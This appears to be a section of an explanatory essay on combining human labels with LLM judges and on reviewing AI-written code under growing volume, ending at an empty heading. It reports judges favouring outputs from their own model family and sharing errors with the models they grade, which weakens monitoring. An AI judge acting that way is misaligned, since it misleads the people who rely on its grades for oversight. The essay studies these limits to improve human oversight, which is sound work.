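Active learning chooses which examples to label based on one model's weaknesses, but training data often outlasts the model. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that a second model trained on examples chosen for the first did not consistently beat one trained on randomly chosen examples. They also point out that a team can't easily tell in advance which method suits its task, because trying several would use up the labels it hopes to save.

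*Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) explains that teams often use a small, fast model to select examples, because selection has to run repeatedly, and then train a larger model on the labels. The larger model can end up worse than if it had trained on the same number of labels chosen without active learning. If the small model handles slang poorly, for instance, people will label a lot of slang, even if the larger model already handles it well.

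Google's loop avoids this problem at first, because the model that helps select the ads also trains on them. The problem returns when Google replaces that model. Xu and colleagues instead avoid it by using the selected human labels to train a reward model, which then labels the whole dataset. The next model trains on every pair rather than a skewed selection, but it also learns any mistakes the reward model makes.

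## Grading language-model answers

People can also use human labels to measure a model instead of training it. Suppose a team wants to know what share of 100,000 chatbot answers are acceptable. It can afford 1,000 human verdicts, while a model judge can grade every answer cheaply. The judge passes 82% of them. This figure has almost no sampling error, but it could be far off because the judge's error rate is unknown. The team treats its human graders' verdicts as correct, although other graders might disagree with them, as in legal review. An estimate from those verdicts alone would have more sampling error because there are only 1,000 of them.

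### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. The team picks 1,000 answers at random, has people grade them, and compares each human verdict with the judge's. It then calculates

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human − judge) over the sample

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the sample looks like this.

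| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 750 | 70 | 820 |
| Judge fails | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The average difference is (30 − 70) / 1,000, or −4 points, so the estimate is 82 − 4 = 78%.

The judge passed 82% of both the sample and the full set, so its grades did not change the estimate from the 78% of the sample that people passed. The judge's grades matter when the sample is easier or harder than the full set. Suppose that, in a different sample of 1,000 answers, the judge had passed 840 and people had passed 800. The human grades alone would give an estimate of 80%. But the judge passed 84% of this sample and 82% of the full set, which shows that the sample was easier. Subtracting the difference of two percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

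The correction reduces the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. With human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or 1.31 points. With the correction, it depends on the difference between the human and judge verdicts, which is zero for 90% of answers. That difference has a variance of 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984, so the standard error falls to 0.99 points. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 75.4–80.6% to 76.1–79.9%. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take a sample of about 1,740, so at two minutes a verdict, using the judge saves about 25 hours.

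The method doesn't assume that the judge is any good. It requires a random sample, drawn from the same answers that the judge graded.

### What a worse judge is worth

Throughout the table, the judge passes 82% of answers and people pass 78%, but how often they disagree varies. The last two columns show how many human labels it would take, without the judge, to match the precision of 1,000 human labels plus the judge.

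| Judge and people disagree on | Standard error, full correction | Worth in labels, full correction | Worth in labels, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of answers | 0.70 points | 3,550 | 3,620 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1,740 | 1,930 |
| 15% | 1.22 | 1,160 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 860 | 1,170 |
| 30% | 1.73 | 580 | 1,000 |

Once they disagree on more than about 17% of answers, the full correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because it adds the judge's noise to the estimate. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge less influence:

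estimate = human average in the sample + b × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average in the sample)

Setting b to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is about 0.75 when the judge and the human reviewers disagree on 10% of answers, and 0.07 when they disagree on 30%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) reports best values from 0 to 0.72 for a survey in which a language model predicted people's answers to 68 questions, so for at least one question the predictions didn't improve the estimate. The team has to estimate b from its labels, which adds some error when it has few.

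There may be no better model to grade the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. It also reports even smaller savings in practice. In the example, if the judge were right about 78% of the answers, the same share that the chatbot gets right, 1,000 labels with the tuned correction would be only as informative as about 1,110 without it. The example's judge saves more labels because it is right 90% of the time, which is plausible if it has a reference answer to check against.

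### Sorting answers before sampling

A simpler way to use the judge's grades is to sort the answers by grade before anyone labels them. The team labels 820 answers drawn at random from those the judge passed and 180 from those it failed, in proportion to the size of each group. People pass 91.5% of the first group and 16.7% of the second, and the weighted average is again 78%. These 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,930 labels drawn at random without sorting, the same as with the tuned correction. Adding the correction would not improve the estimate, because the judge gave every answer in a group the same grade.

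When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, items in the same group can still have different scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correcting for these differences reduces error. The study used existing human judgments on three sets of preference comparisons (648 to 2,870 items each) and on 19 systems that answered the same 1,000 questions with cited evidence. It revealed to each method only the judgments for the items that method selected, which in the main tests could be up to a quarter of the total. After items were sorted by score into ten bins, the best correction with a fixed coefficient reduced the average squared error by only a further 1.0% to 5.3%. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from score bins and a weighted average of the human judgments, which requires no fitted model.

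### Labelling uncertain answers more often

Proportional sampling puts most labels on answers where the judge is nearly always right. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) instead makes an answer more likely to be labeled when the model is less certain about it, and weights each label by one over the probability that the answer was chosen.

Suppose the judge is sure about 80,000 answers and unsure about 20,000, and the team labels 500 from each group.

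| | Answers | Judge passes | People pass | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sure | 80,000 | 86% | 85% | 1 in 160 | 160 |
| Judge unsure | 20,000 | 66% | 50% | 1 in 40 | 40 |

People pass 425 of the first 500 answers and 250 of the second 500. Each answer in the first group represents 160 answers and each in the second represents 40, so the estimated total is 68,000 + 10,000 passes, or 78%. Without the weights, the team would report 675 passes out of 1,000, or 67.5%. Using the unweighted labels to correct the judge's pass rate would also give a biased estimate. The judge is one point too generous in the first group and 16 points too generous in the second, so an unweighted average puts its error at 8.5 points instead of 4 and the corrected estimate at 73.5% instead of 78%. Adding more labels without weighting them would make the team more confident in the wrong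 figure.

With the weights and the full correction, the standard error falls to 0.93 points and the labels are equivalent to about 2,000. If people and the judge disagree on 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, the best split would be about 630 labels to 370. This follows from a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the quantity to be estimated.

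The weights can make the estimate unreliable when the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose it is highly confident about 50,000 answers and the team labels only ten of them. Each label then represents 5,000 answers, and a single unexpected failure lowers the estimate by five points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals in this way, and proposes a more cautious form of sampling. If the team labels none of the 50,000, it can't find the errors among them, and weighting can't correct the estimate.

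Liu and colleagues adapted this cautious method for the 19 question-answering systems. It beat random labelling within the same procedure for 18 of them, but beat proportional sampling from score bins for only four. They also tested procedures that use a first batch of labels to estimate where human verdicts vary. The best of these reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with dividing labels by score alone. But its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, it helped in only one of eight settings. More accurate scores for individual systems also didn't always help identify the best one.

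Unequal sampling is easiest to justify when the team plans it in advance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to choose the number of human and model ratings before a study begins, with more human ratings for the kinds of answer on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Because the researchers set the selection probabilities themselves, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts badly.

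### Judges that abstain

An accurate average doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the example, about 22,000 of the 100,000 answers are unacceptable, and the judge passes 7,000 of them, so its recall for bad answers is only 68%. It also rejects 3,000 good answers, yet its verdicts match people's 90% of the time. To catch more errors, the team has to decide which of the judge's verdicts to accept.

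Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. They choose the threshold to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with people on the verdicts that remain. The judge's task is to say which of two answers is better, and the procedure has four steps:

1. People label about 500 pairs of answers.
2. Software starts with a very strict threshold, at which the judge decides only the pairs it is most confident about.
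3. It counts the disagreements with people among those pairs and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before this upper limit exceeds the rate of disagreement that the team will tolerate.

Suppose the team will tolerate 10% disagreement. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 of the 500 pairs and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit at 90% confidence is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge decides 300 pairs and disagrees on 27, or 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so the software keeps the stricter threshold.

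A guarantee is of little use if the judge abstains from nearly everything, so the confidence score has to separate good verdicts from bad ones. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times with different examples of human preferences and average the results, so confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree. This raised the AUROC to 0.72. To save money, they start with a small model and escalate to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 only when confidence is too low.

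They tested the method on real human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. They set a target of 85% agreement and repeated the test 1,000 times, each time with a different random split of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 when it is at least 85% confident | 95.2% | 0.1% |
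| GPT-4 with the lowest threshold that meets the target on the 500 labels | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with thresholds set as above | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row shows why the upper limit matters. A threshold that just meets the target on 500 labels will miss it on new data about half the time. With the full method, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. Whether the method saves computing costs depends on the number of simulated annotators. With five, the three judges cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. A version with one simulated annotator costs about a third less than asking GPT-4 once about every pair and still judges 60.9% of them.

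If a team applied these rates to 100,000 pairs, people would have to judge about 36,800, which would take over 1,200 hours at two minutes each. About 9,000 of the accepted verdicts would still disagree with people, because the guarantee covers average agreement, not each verdict. The pairs the judges leave to people are also harder for people to judge. In a separate check with a 90% target, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the judges decided, compared with 82% on pairs where the judges abstained. A single human verdict is therefore less reliable on abstained pairs, and some may need several reviewers.

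### Dividing a labelling budget across tasks

A team often has several kinds of answer to grade, such as translations, medical advice and code, and must divide its labels among them. Ye and colleagues extend Neyman's rule to this problem. Each task should get labels in proportion to

√(w × A / c)

where w is the task's importance, c the cost of a label, and A the variation in human verdicts that remains after the best use of the judge. The team doesn't know A in advance, so the method learns it from the labels as they arrive. It gives each new label to the task where it could reduce the error most for its cost, and gives the benefit of the doubt to tasks with few labels so far.

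In a simulation with 2,000 labels, this matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer labels. Ye and colleagues also tested it on the 68-question survey, which more than 2,000 people had answered. A language model had predicted each person's answers from their profile. In this test, the method reduced the number of labels needed by at most 4.5%.

Ordinary differences between tasks should produce only a small saving. If one task has four times as much remaining variation as another, the best way to divide 1,000 labels is to give it 667 and the other 333. This lowers the total squared error by only 10% compared with giving each task 500. In scenarios where the researchers made importance, cost and difficulty all vary strongly, the error fell by up to 40%. The method is therefore most useful to a team whose tasks differ a great deal in how much an error matters or how much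 an expert charges. The survey measured people's opinions, so it doesn't show how well the method works for grading answers.

### Checking part of a judgment

Reviewers can also save labour by checking only part of an item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model scores all ten, and a person checks only a few. An aspect is worth checking if human scores on it vary in ways the model doesn't predict and that variation helps predict the overall score.

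The size of the gap between model and human scores doesn't by itself determine how much human review would help. If the model always rates clarity two points too high, software can subtract two points without a person's help. If the model gives every paper the same score for originality, a person can add a lot, even if that score is right on average.

In tests on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human scores on three aspects predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as human scores on all ten. The average error was within 0.013 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Rules that picked the most important aspects, or those where model and human disagreed most, did substantially worse. The same three aspects were best for every paper, so a team with similar data could choose them once instead of having software choose for each paper.

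However, the human scores for each aspect came from a language model that inferred them from old reviews, and no reviewers were asked to check just three aspects. Those reviewers had read the whole paper, and a review's text naturally reflects the reviewer's overall score. Tan and colleagues checked for this by predicting scores from a different reviewer's text, and the result held. Even if three aspects are enough, a reviewer may still have to read most of the paper to judge the strength of its evidence, so the time saved could be much less than 70%.

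### Ranking by what a reviewer can fix

The allocation methods so far aim to improve estimates. Park and colleagues instead aim to correct the answers, using the queue described earlier, which ranks answers by how much a review would achieve. With time to review a fifth of the answers, this queue left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for a queue ranked only by risk. With time to review two-fifths, the figures were 56% and 70%.

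The ranking depends on assumed values for how easily a reviewer can correct each type of error, from 1.0 for a wrong number down to 0.09 for a claim that overstates its evidence. These values don't have to be exact, because the value-based queue still won in 84% of trials when the researchers randomly shifted their components by up to 0.3. The result depends more on the researchers' rules for what counts as repairable. A real reviewer who can't correct an overstated claim can still delete it or withhold the answer. If that counted as a success, the risk-based queue would score much better.

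### Errors that the judge shares

A language model that grades answers may be most likely to miss errors it would have made. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which language models favoured their own outputs and those of related models. A team that has one model review another's code faces the same risk.

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 answers repeat a false claim about a medicine, and the judge marks them correct. A random sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 20 of them. If the human graders recognize the claim as false, those 20 will rightly lower the corrected estimate by about two points. Prediction-powered inference therefore corrects for errors that the judge shares with the model, as long as people grade independently and don't rely on a reference answer that a similar model wrote.

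Letting the judge abstain doesn't catch these 2,000 errors, because the judge is confident in all of them. A calibration set of 500 would contain about ten, or 2%, which is well within the 10% tolerance. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the system misses every instance of the most dangerous error.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the judge passes 84% of answers from a model in its own family and 80% from a rival, while people would pass 76% and 79%. If the team subtracts the average error of 4.5 points from both of the judge's pass rates, the model from the judge's family still scores four points higher, although people would pass more of the rival's answers. The team needs a separate human sample for each model, which halves the labels available for each.

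Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is m / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that correlated errors can reduce real panels to a few effective votes.

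*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of an error shared by six open models. The researchers gave the models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria. They told the models to declare the case undecided if each answer won on at least one criterion, and not to count which answer won more. The models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 choices stayed the same, and all 577 were for the answer that won on more criteria. A vote among these models would tend to confirm the error.

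Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated violations, leaving two in 9,720 judgments. But when models judged real answers and the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria, even GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption its verdict depended on in 30% of 400 conflicts. The missing rule needs to be written down, since no judge can infer it reliably.

### When the answers change

Both the corrected estimate and the abstaining judge require human labels from the same population as the answers to be graded. Suppose the team measures a correction of −4 points and keeps using it after an update to the chatbot. If the new version writes longer, more persuasive answers and the judge's scores become ten points too high, every corrected estimate will be six points too high. The calculated standard error will still be about one point, because it measures only random sampling variation.

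A guarantee about how often people agree with a judge's accepted verdicts can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the judge stays equally good at each kind of question. Suppose the guarantee is 90% agreement, and people agree with 95% of the accepted verdicts on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. If 10% of the accepted verdicts are on hard questions, overall agreement is 92.5%. If 40% are, it falls to 85%.

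Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. This is encouraging for a team grading a new model, but the change was mild because all the comparisons came from the same site and similar users. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, examine whether a judge trained on today's answers can grade those of later models. A team can check for changes in the judge's accuracy by having people label a small random sample after each update and comparing the judge's error rate with the old one. With 200 labels and disagreement on about a tenth of answers, the average difference between the judge's grades and people's has a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is small enough to notice a shift from −4 to −10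 most of the time, but not one from −4 to −6.

### Asking the same model again

When a judge is unsure, the least expensive way to escalate is to prompt it to reconsider. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) tested this on a task that resembles legal review, choosing which medical papers to include in a survey of the evidence. A small model, gpt-5.4-mini, read the titles and abstracts of 6,932 papers in eight collections. If it reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "unclear" or "borderline", the software showed it a second classifier's analysis and prompted it to reconsider. This happened for an average of 22% of the papers in each collection. The model reportedly never changed its decision, which Rahgozar and Mortezaagha call decisive evidence against such designs.

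The published figures are too inconsistent to support so firm a conclusion. The first pass used the same prompt as the single-pass baseline, with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. If no decision changed afterwards, the two methods should have had nearly identical results. Yet in the collection on urinary incontinence, precision rose from 23% with one pass to 28% with two, and recall fell from 85% to 81%. The token counts are also hard to explain. Asking again about 22% of the papers should have raised the number of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, by at least a fifth. The reported figures are 323 tokens per paper with two passes and 324 with one. The study attributes this to papers that didn't need the extra analysis, but the baseline never included that analysis either.

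One possible cause is how the software stored the model's responses to avoid paying for the same call twice. As the paper describes it, the label on each stored response identified the paper, the method, the classifier's decision and the model, but not which pass it came from. The second request may therefore have returned the stored first answer. That would produce exactly zero changes, although it wouldn't by itself explain the differences in precision and recall. Finding out whether the model really never changes its answers would require repeating the test with separate labels for the two passes.

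## Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any of it, so software companies already had a step where a person could reject a bad change. AI tools now produce so many changes that some companies use other AI tools for much of the review.

A developer who wants to alter a program edits a separate copy and proposes the result as a pull request, which shows every line added or removed. The request then goes through these steps:

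1. Automated tests run on the altered program.
2. A reviewer, usually someone who knows that part of the program, reads the changed lines and comments on them. An AI reviewer may comment too.
3. The author answers the comments and revises the code, and steps 1 and 2 repeat.
4. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change and merges it into the main program.
5. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can revert it by merging a new change that undoes it.

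An AI coding agent can write 500 lines in minutes, but a reviewer still has to work out what the code does and whether the program needs it. Before agents arrived, open-source developers already spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on review, and developers at Google spent 3.2 hours, according to figures cited in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024).

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes each merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably close to the most that such a target can achieve.

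The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI caused only part of this increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Other versions of the comparison gave an average effect since adoption of between 14% and 42%. The estimates are also less certain because developers chose when to start using AI. But reviewers had to deal with all the extra changes, whether or not AI caused them.

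The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows what happened to every 100 changes the company used to handle, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
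| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports the same four percentages, but it doesn't independently confirm them because its source is the same study, which He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published on 1 July 2026.

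Human review slowed before the company began to bypass it. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first edit to merge. That figure later fell, mainly because more changes skipped human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 or more before the surge.

### What a flat revert rate can show

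He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. If lax review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to undo them and the revert rate should have risen.

The revert rate says much less about faults that engineers don't notice or don't undo, because it is the product of two shares:

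revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone reverts

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 4% of them are faulty, and engineers revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 2%, and 20 faulty changes stay in the program each month. If the company later merges 3,100 changes a month, 8% of them are faulty, and engineers revert a quarter of the faulty ones, the revert rate is still 2%, but 186 faulty changes stay in the program each month.

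Engineers might revert a smaller share because some faults go unnoticed for months, especially if nobody read the code. Other faults are hard to undo because later changes depend on them. AI also makes it easier to write a fix, so a developer may patch the faulty change instead of reverting it.

The company's data are consistent with more patching. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, a developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old bugs rather than new ones, so He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging a change labelled as AI-written. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new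 feature, which suggests that they were busier in general. The test covered two weeks at most, so it misses faults that surfaced later, and it also misses fixes by other developers.

AI-labelled changes were 6.7 points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This doesn't show how often engineers had to undo AI-written code. A more direct test of quality would be for experienced engineers to read a random sample of the changes that merged without human review, and for the company to trace each outage to the change that caused it.

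### Slower review at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work and calls the two economists its collaborators. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these results from the November 2026 update.

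| | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Chen and Stratton estimate the effect by comparing firms that adopted the tools at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and its engineers go from 100 changes a month to 140 by June, while a firm that won't adopt until July goes from 100 to 110. The second firm's increase is used as an estimate of how much the first firm's output would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 30 changes a month. The estimate is wrong if the first firm adopted agents because it was about to start a big project, which would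 have raised its output even without AI.

An issue is an entry in a team's task list, such as a bug to fix or a feature to build, and resolving one doesn't necessarily mean releasing anything to customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a separate study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, does measure releases. It found that three generations of AI tools together increased commits, the saved edits that make up a change, by 180%, but increased releases by only 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, attributes the difference to the human-led tasks that come after coding. Those tasks include more than review, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference is due to review.

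Woodruff had expected most teams to approve AI-written code with barely a glance, but takes the longer review times as evidence that they are reading it more carefully. The staffing figures give only limited support for this. Review labour rose by almost exactly as much as the number of lines, so reviewers seem to have spent about the same effort per line as before. Much of the extra time was probably spent waiting, since a change also waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start. The fall in coding labour may be less certain than the rise in review labour. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis by Chen and Stratton, answered "Maybe not" to the question in its title.

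Firms can't easily clear the backlog by hiring, because 82.8% of reviews come from someone who already knows the code. New engineers have to learn a part of the program before they can review it well.

Review became thinner at the company studied by He and colleagues, but slower at the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data. This may be because volume tripled at that company but rose by only about a third at the typical firm. The company also had a period of slow review before it started approving changes automatically, and other firms may follow the same path as their output grows.

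The incentive to speed up code review will be strong. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that approval times fall in the same way whether reviewers have better tools or have stopped reading the code.

### Sorting changes by risk

A company that can't read everything can decide in advance which changes need a reader. A simple scheme has three tiers:

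| Tier | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Correcting a spelling mistake in the manual | Merges once the tests and an AI reviewer pass it |
| Spot check | Adding a chart to an internal web page | Merges the same way, and an engineer later reads a random sample |
| Full review | Changing how customers log in | An engineer who knows the code reads every line before it merges |

Vaughan (2026) gives sample rules for a coding agent. They limit each pull request to 200 lines and require a test of the changed code. A person must approve anything that affects security, whatever the AI reviewer concludes, and changes to login, billing or data deletion never merge automatically.

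The right boundaries between review tiers depend on how much harm a failure would do. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer might reasonably put almost everything in the automatic tier.

The engineers responsible for each part of the program are best placed to set its tier, because they know what depends on it. Software can then apply their rules based on the files a change touches. The change's author shouldn't be able to choose a lower tier, being the person most likely to want a quick merge. An AI reviewer can move a change up a tier, but letting it move one down is riskier because it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

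Sorting changes by whether AI wrote them is less useful when AI writes most of them. Woodruff mentions a firm that required a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code after such code caused outages. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of changes had an AI label by April 2026, so the same rule would have sent nearly all changes to senior engineers.

### A one-word change

A one-word edit can do serious damage, so the size of a change is an unreliable basis for tiers, even though software can measure it instantly. Suppose a company runs a nightly job that deletes an account if the customer has closed it and nobody has used it for 90 days. An agent tidying the code changes "and" to "or". Of the company's million accounts, 20,000 are closed, 300,000 have been unused for 90 days, and 15,000 are both. The job should delete 15,000 accounts but will now delete 305,000 (20,000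 + 300,000 − 15,000).

The tests may not catch this. Suppose one test checks that the job deletes a closed account unused for a year, and another checks that it keeps an open account used yesterday. Both versions of the code pass both tests. Only a test with an account that meets just one of the two conditions, such as an open account unused for a year, would reveal the mistake.

A size-based rule would merge this change automatically but send an engineer a 1,500-line change that only renames a variable. The earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost would send this change to an engineer and merge the renaming automatically. The figures here are invented, including the reviewer's cost of $90 an hour.

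| | One-word change | 1,500-line rename |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that a reviewer catches the error | 80% | 50% |
| Loss if it gets through | $5,000,000 | $500 |
| Expected benefit of review | $4,000 | $5 |
| Cost of review | $15 (10 minutes) | $180 (2 hours) |

Reverting the one-word change would restore the code but not the accounts. It would count as one revert in the company's statistics, the same as reverting a misplaced button.

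Vaughan's rule on data deletion would catch the change if the condition is in a file that the rule covers, but it could miss the change if the deletion job gets the condition from a file that many parts of the program use. Software can reduce this risk by tracing which code depends on the changed line and raising the review tier if any of that code deletes data, moves money or controls access.

### Limiting what enters the queue

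Open-source projects have less control than companies over how much code is proposed, because they take proposals from strangers as well as from their own developers. Scientific American notes that some projects have reported a rise in low-quality AI submissions that take up their core developers' time. Apache DataFusion, free software for running database queries, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts submitting their first pull request more than tripled between June and October.

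Lamb (2026), a reviewer on the project, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he used to feel he owed every contributor a careful review, because a pull request took real effort and so showed commitment. A short prompt to an agent can now produce a pull request. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500. Much of the code was "correct" but solved the wrong problem or one that nobody had. An AI reviewer that only checks whether code matches its description would approve such a change.

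The project made several changes:

- Contributors who can't merge code themselves may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- Reviewers turn away submissions from agents that work without meaningful human oversight.
- They more readily close requests from prolific authors who ignore comments or reply with unedited AI text.
- Tests run on the contributor's own computing allowance. On some days, jobs had waited more than seven hours to start, and this cut the wait to minutes.

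Under the limit of three, how often a contributor can submit requests depends on how fast reviewers work. A contributor can submit about three every two weeks if each review takes two weeks, but only three every six weeks if it takes six. But the limit applies to each account rather than to the whole queue, so 167 accounts with three requests each could fill a queue of 500. By December the number of open requests was still rising. The rules may have slowed the rise, but Lamb's figures can't show what would have happened without them.

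Lamb also asks for revisions more often, including on changes that others have approved, because he sees maintainers approving code that only an agent seems to have checked. In one case, a contribution of more than 1,200 lines came back as 191 lines that clearly showed what had changed. Asking for revisions takes a reviewer's time at first but leaves less code for everyone to maintain.

### Charging for reviewers' time

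*Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping reviewers' hours and charging for submissions that take up an unusual amount of their time. The proposal is for patent offices, journals and, with more reservations, courts. Hiring isn't enough, according to the paper's calculation, because if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years.

The charge depends on features that software can count. For each one, the software divides the submission's figure by the median for past submissions, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together. (An institution can also give some features more weight than others.)

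Suppose a software project's typical change has 60 lines in four files, and someone submits 480 lines in eight files. The score is 8 × 2 = 16. If the project allows scores up to 4 without a wait, the submission's score is four times the threshold. With a base wait of two hours, the submitter would have to wait eight hours.

Instead of paying a fee, the submitter waits, with an identity check at the start and end. A fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many individuals, whereas an hour's wait takes an hour of someone's time in either case. The identity check also closes a gap in DataFusion's limit, which a contributor could get around by opening more accounts. Each submission needs its own wait, so 1,000 submissions require 1,000 times as much waiting as one, though a company could still hire people to wait.

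*Flow-by-Flow* presents the waiting scheme to show that such a charge is possible, but doesn't recommend adopting it in its current form. It recommends starting with limits on submissions per verified person, which did well in its simulations when submissions were increasing quickly. Those simulations use assumed growth rates, and nobody has tried the full scheme.

A charge based on size would also miss small but dangerous changes, just as a tier based on size does. The one-word change to the deletion job would score 1 and go straight into the queue. That is reasonable for a charge, which is meant to reflect the reviewer's time rather than the danger to users, but a project would still need risk tiers after admitting a submission.

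### Good newcomers

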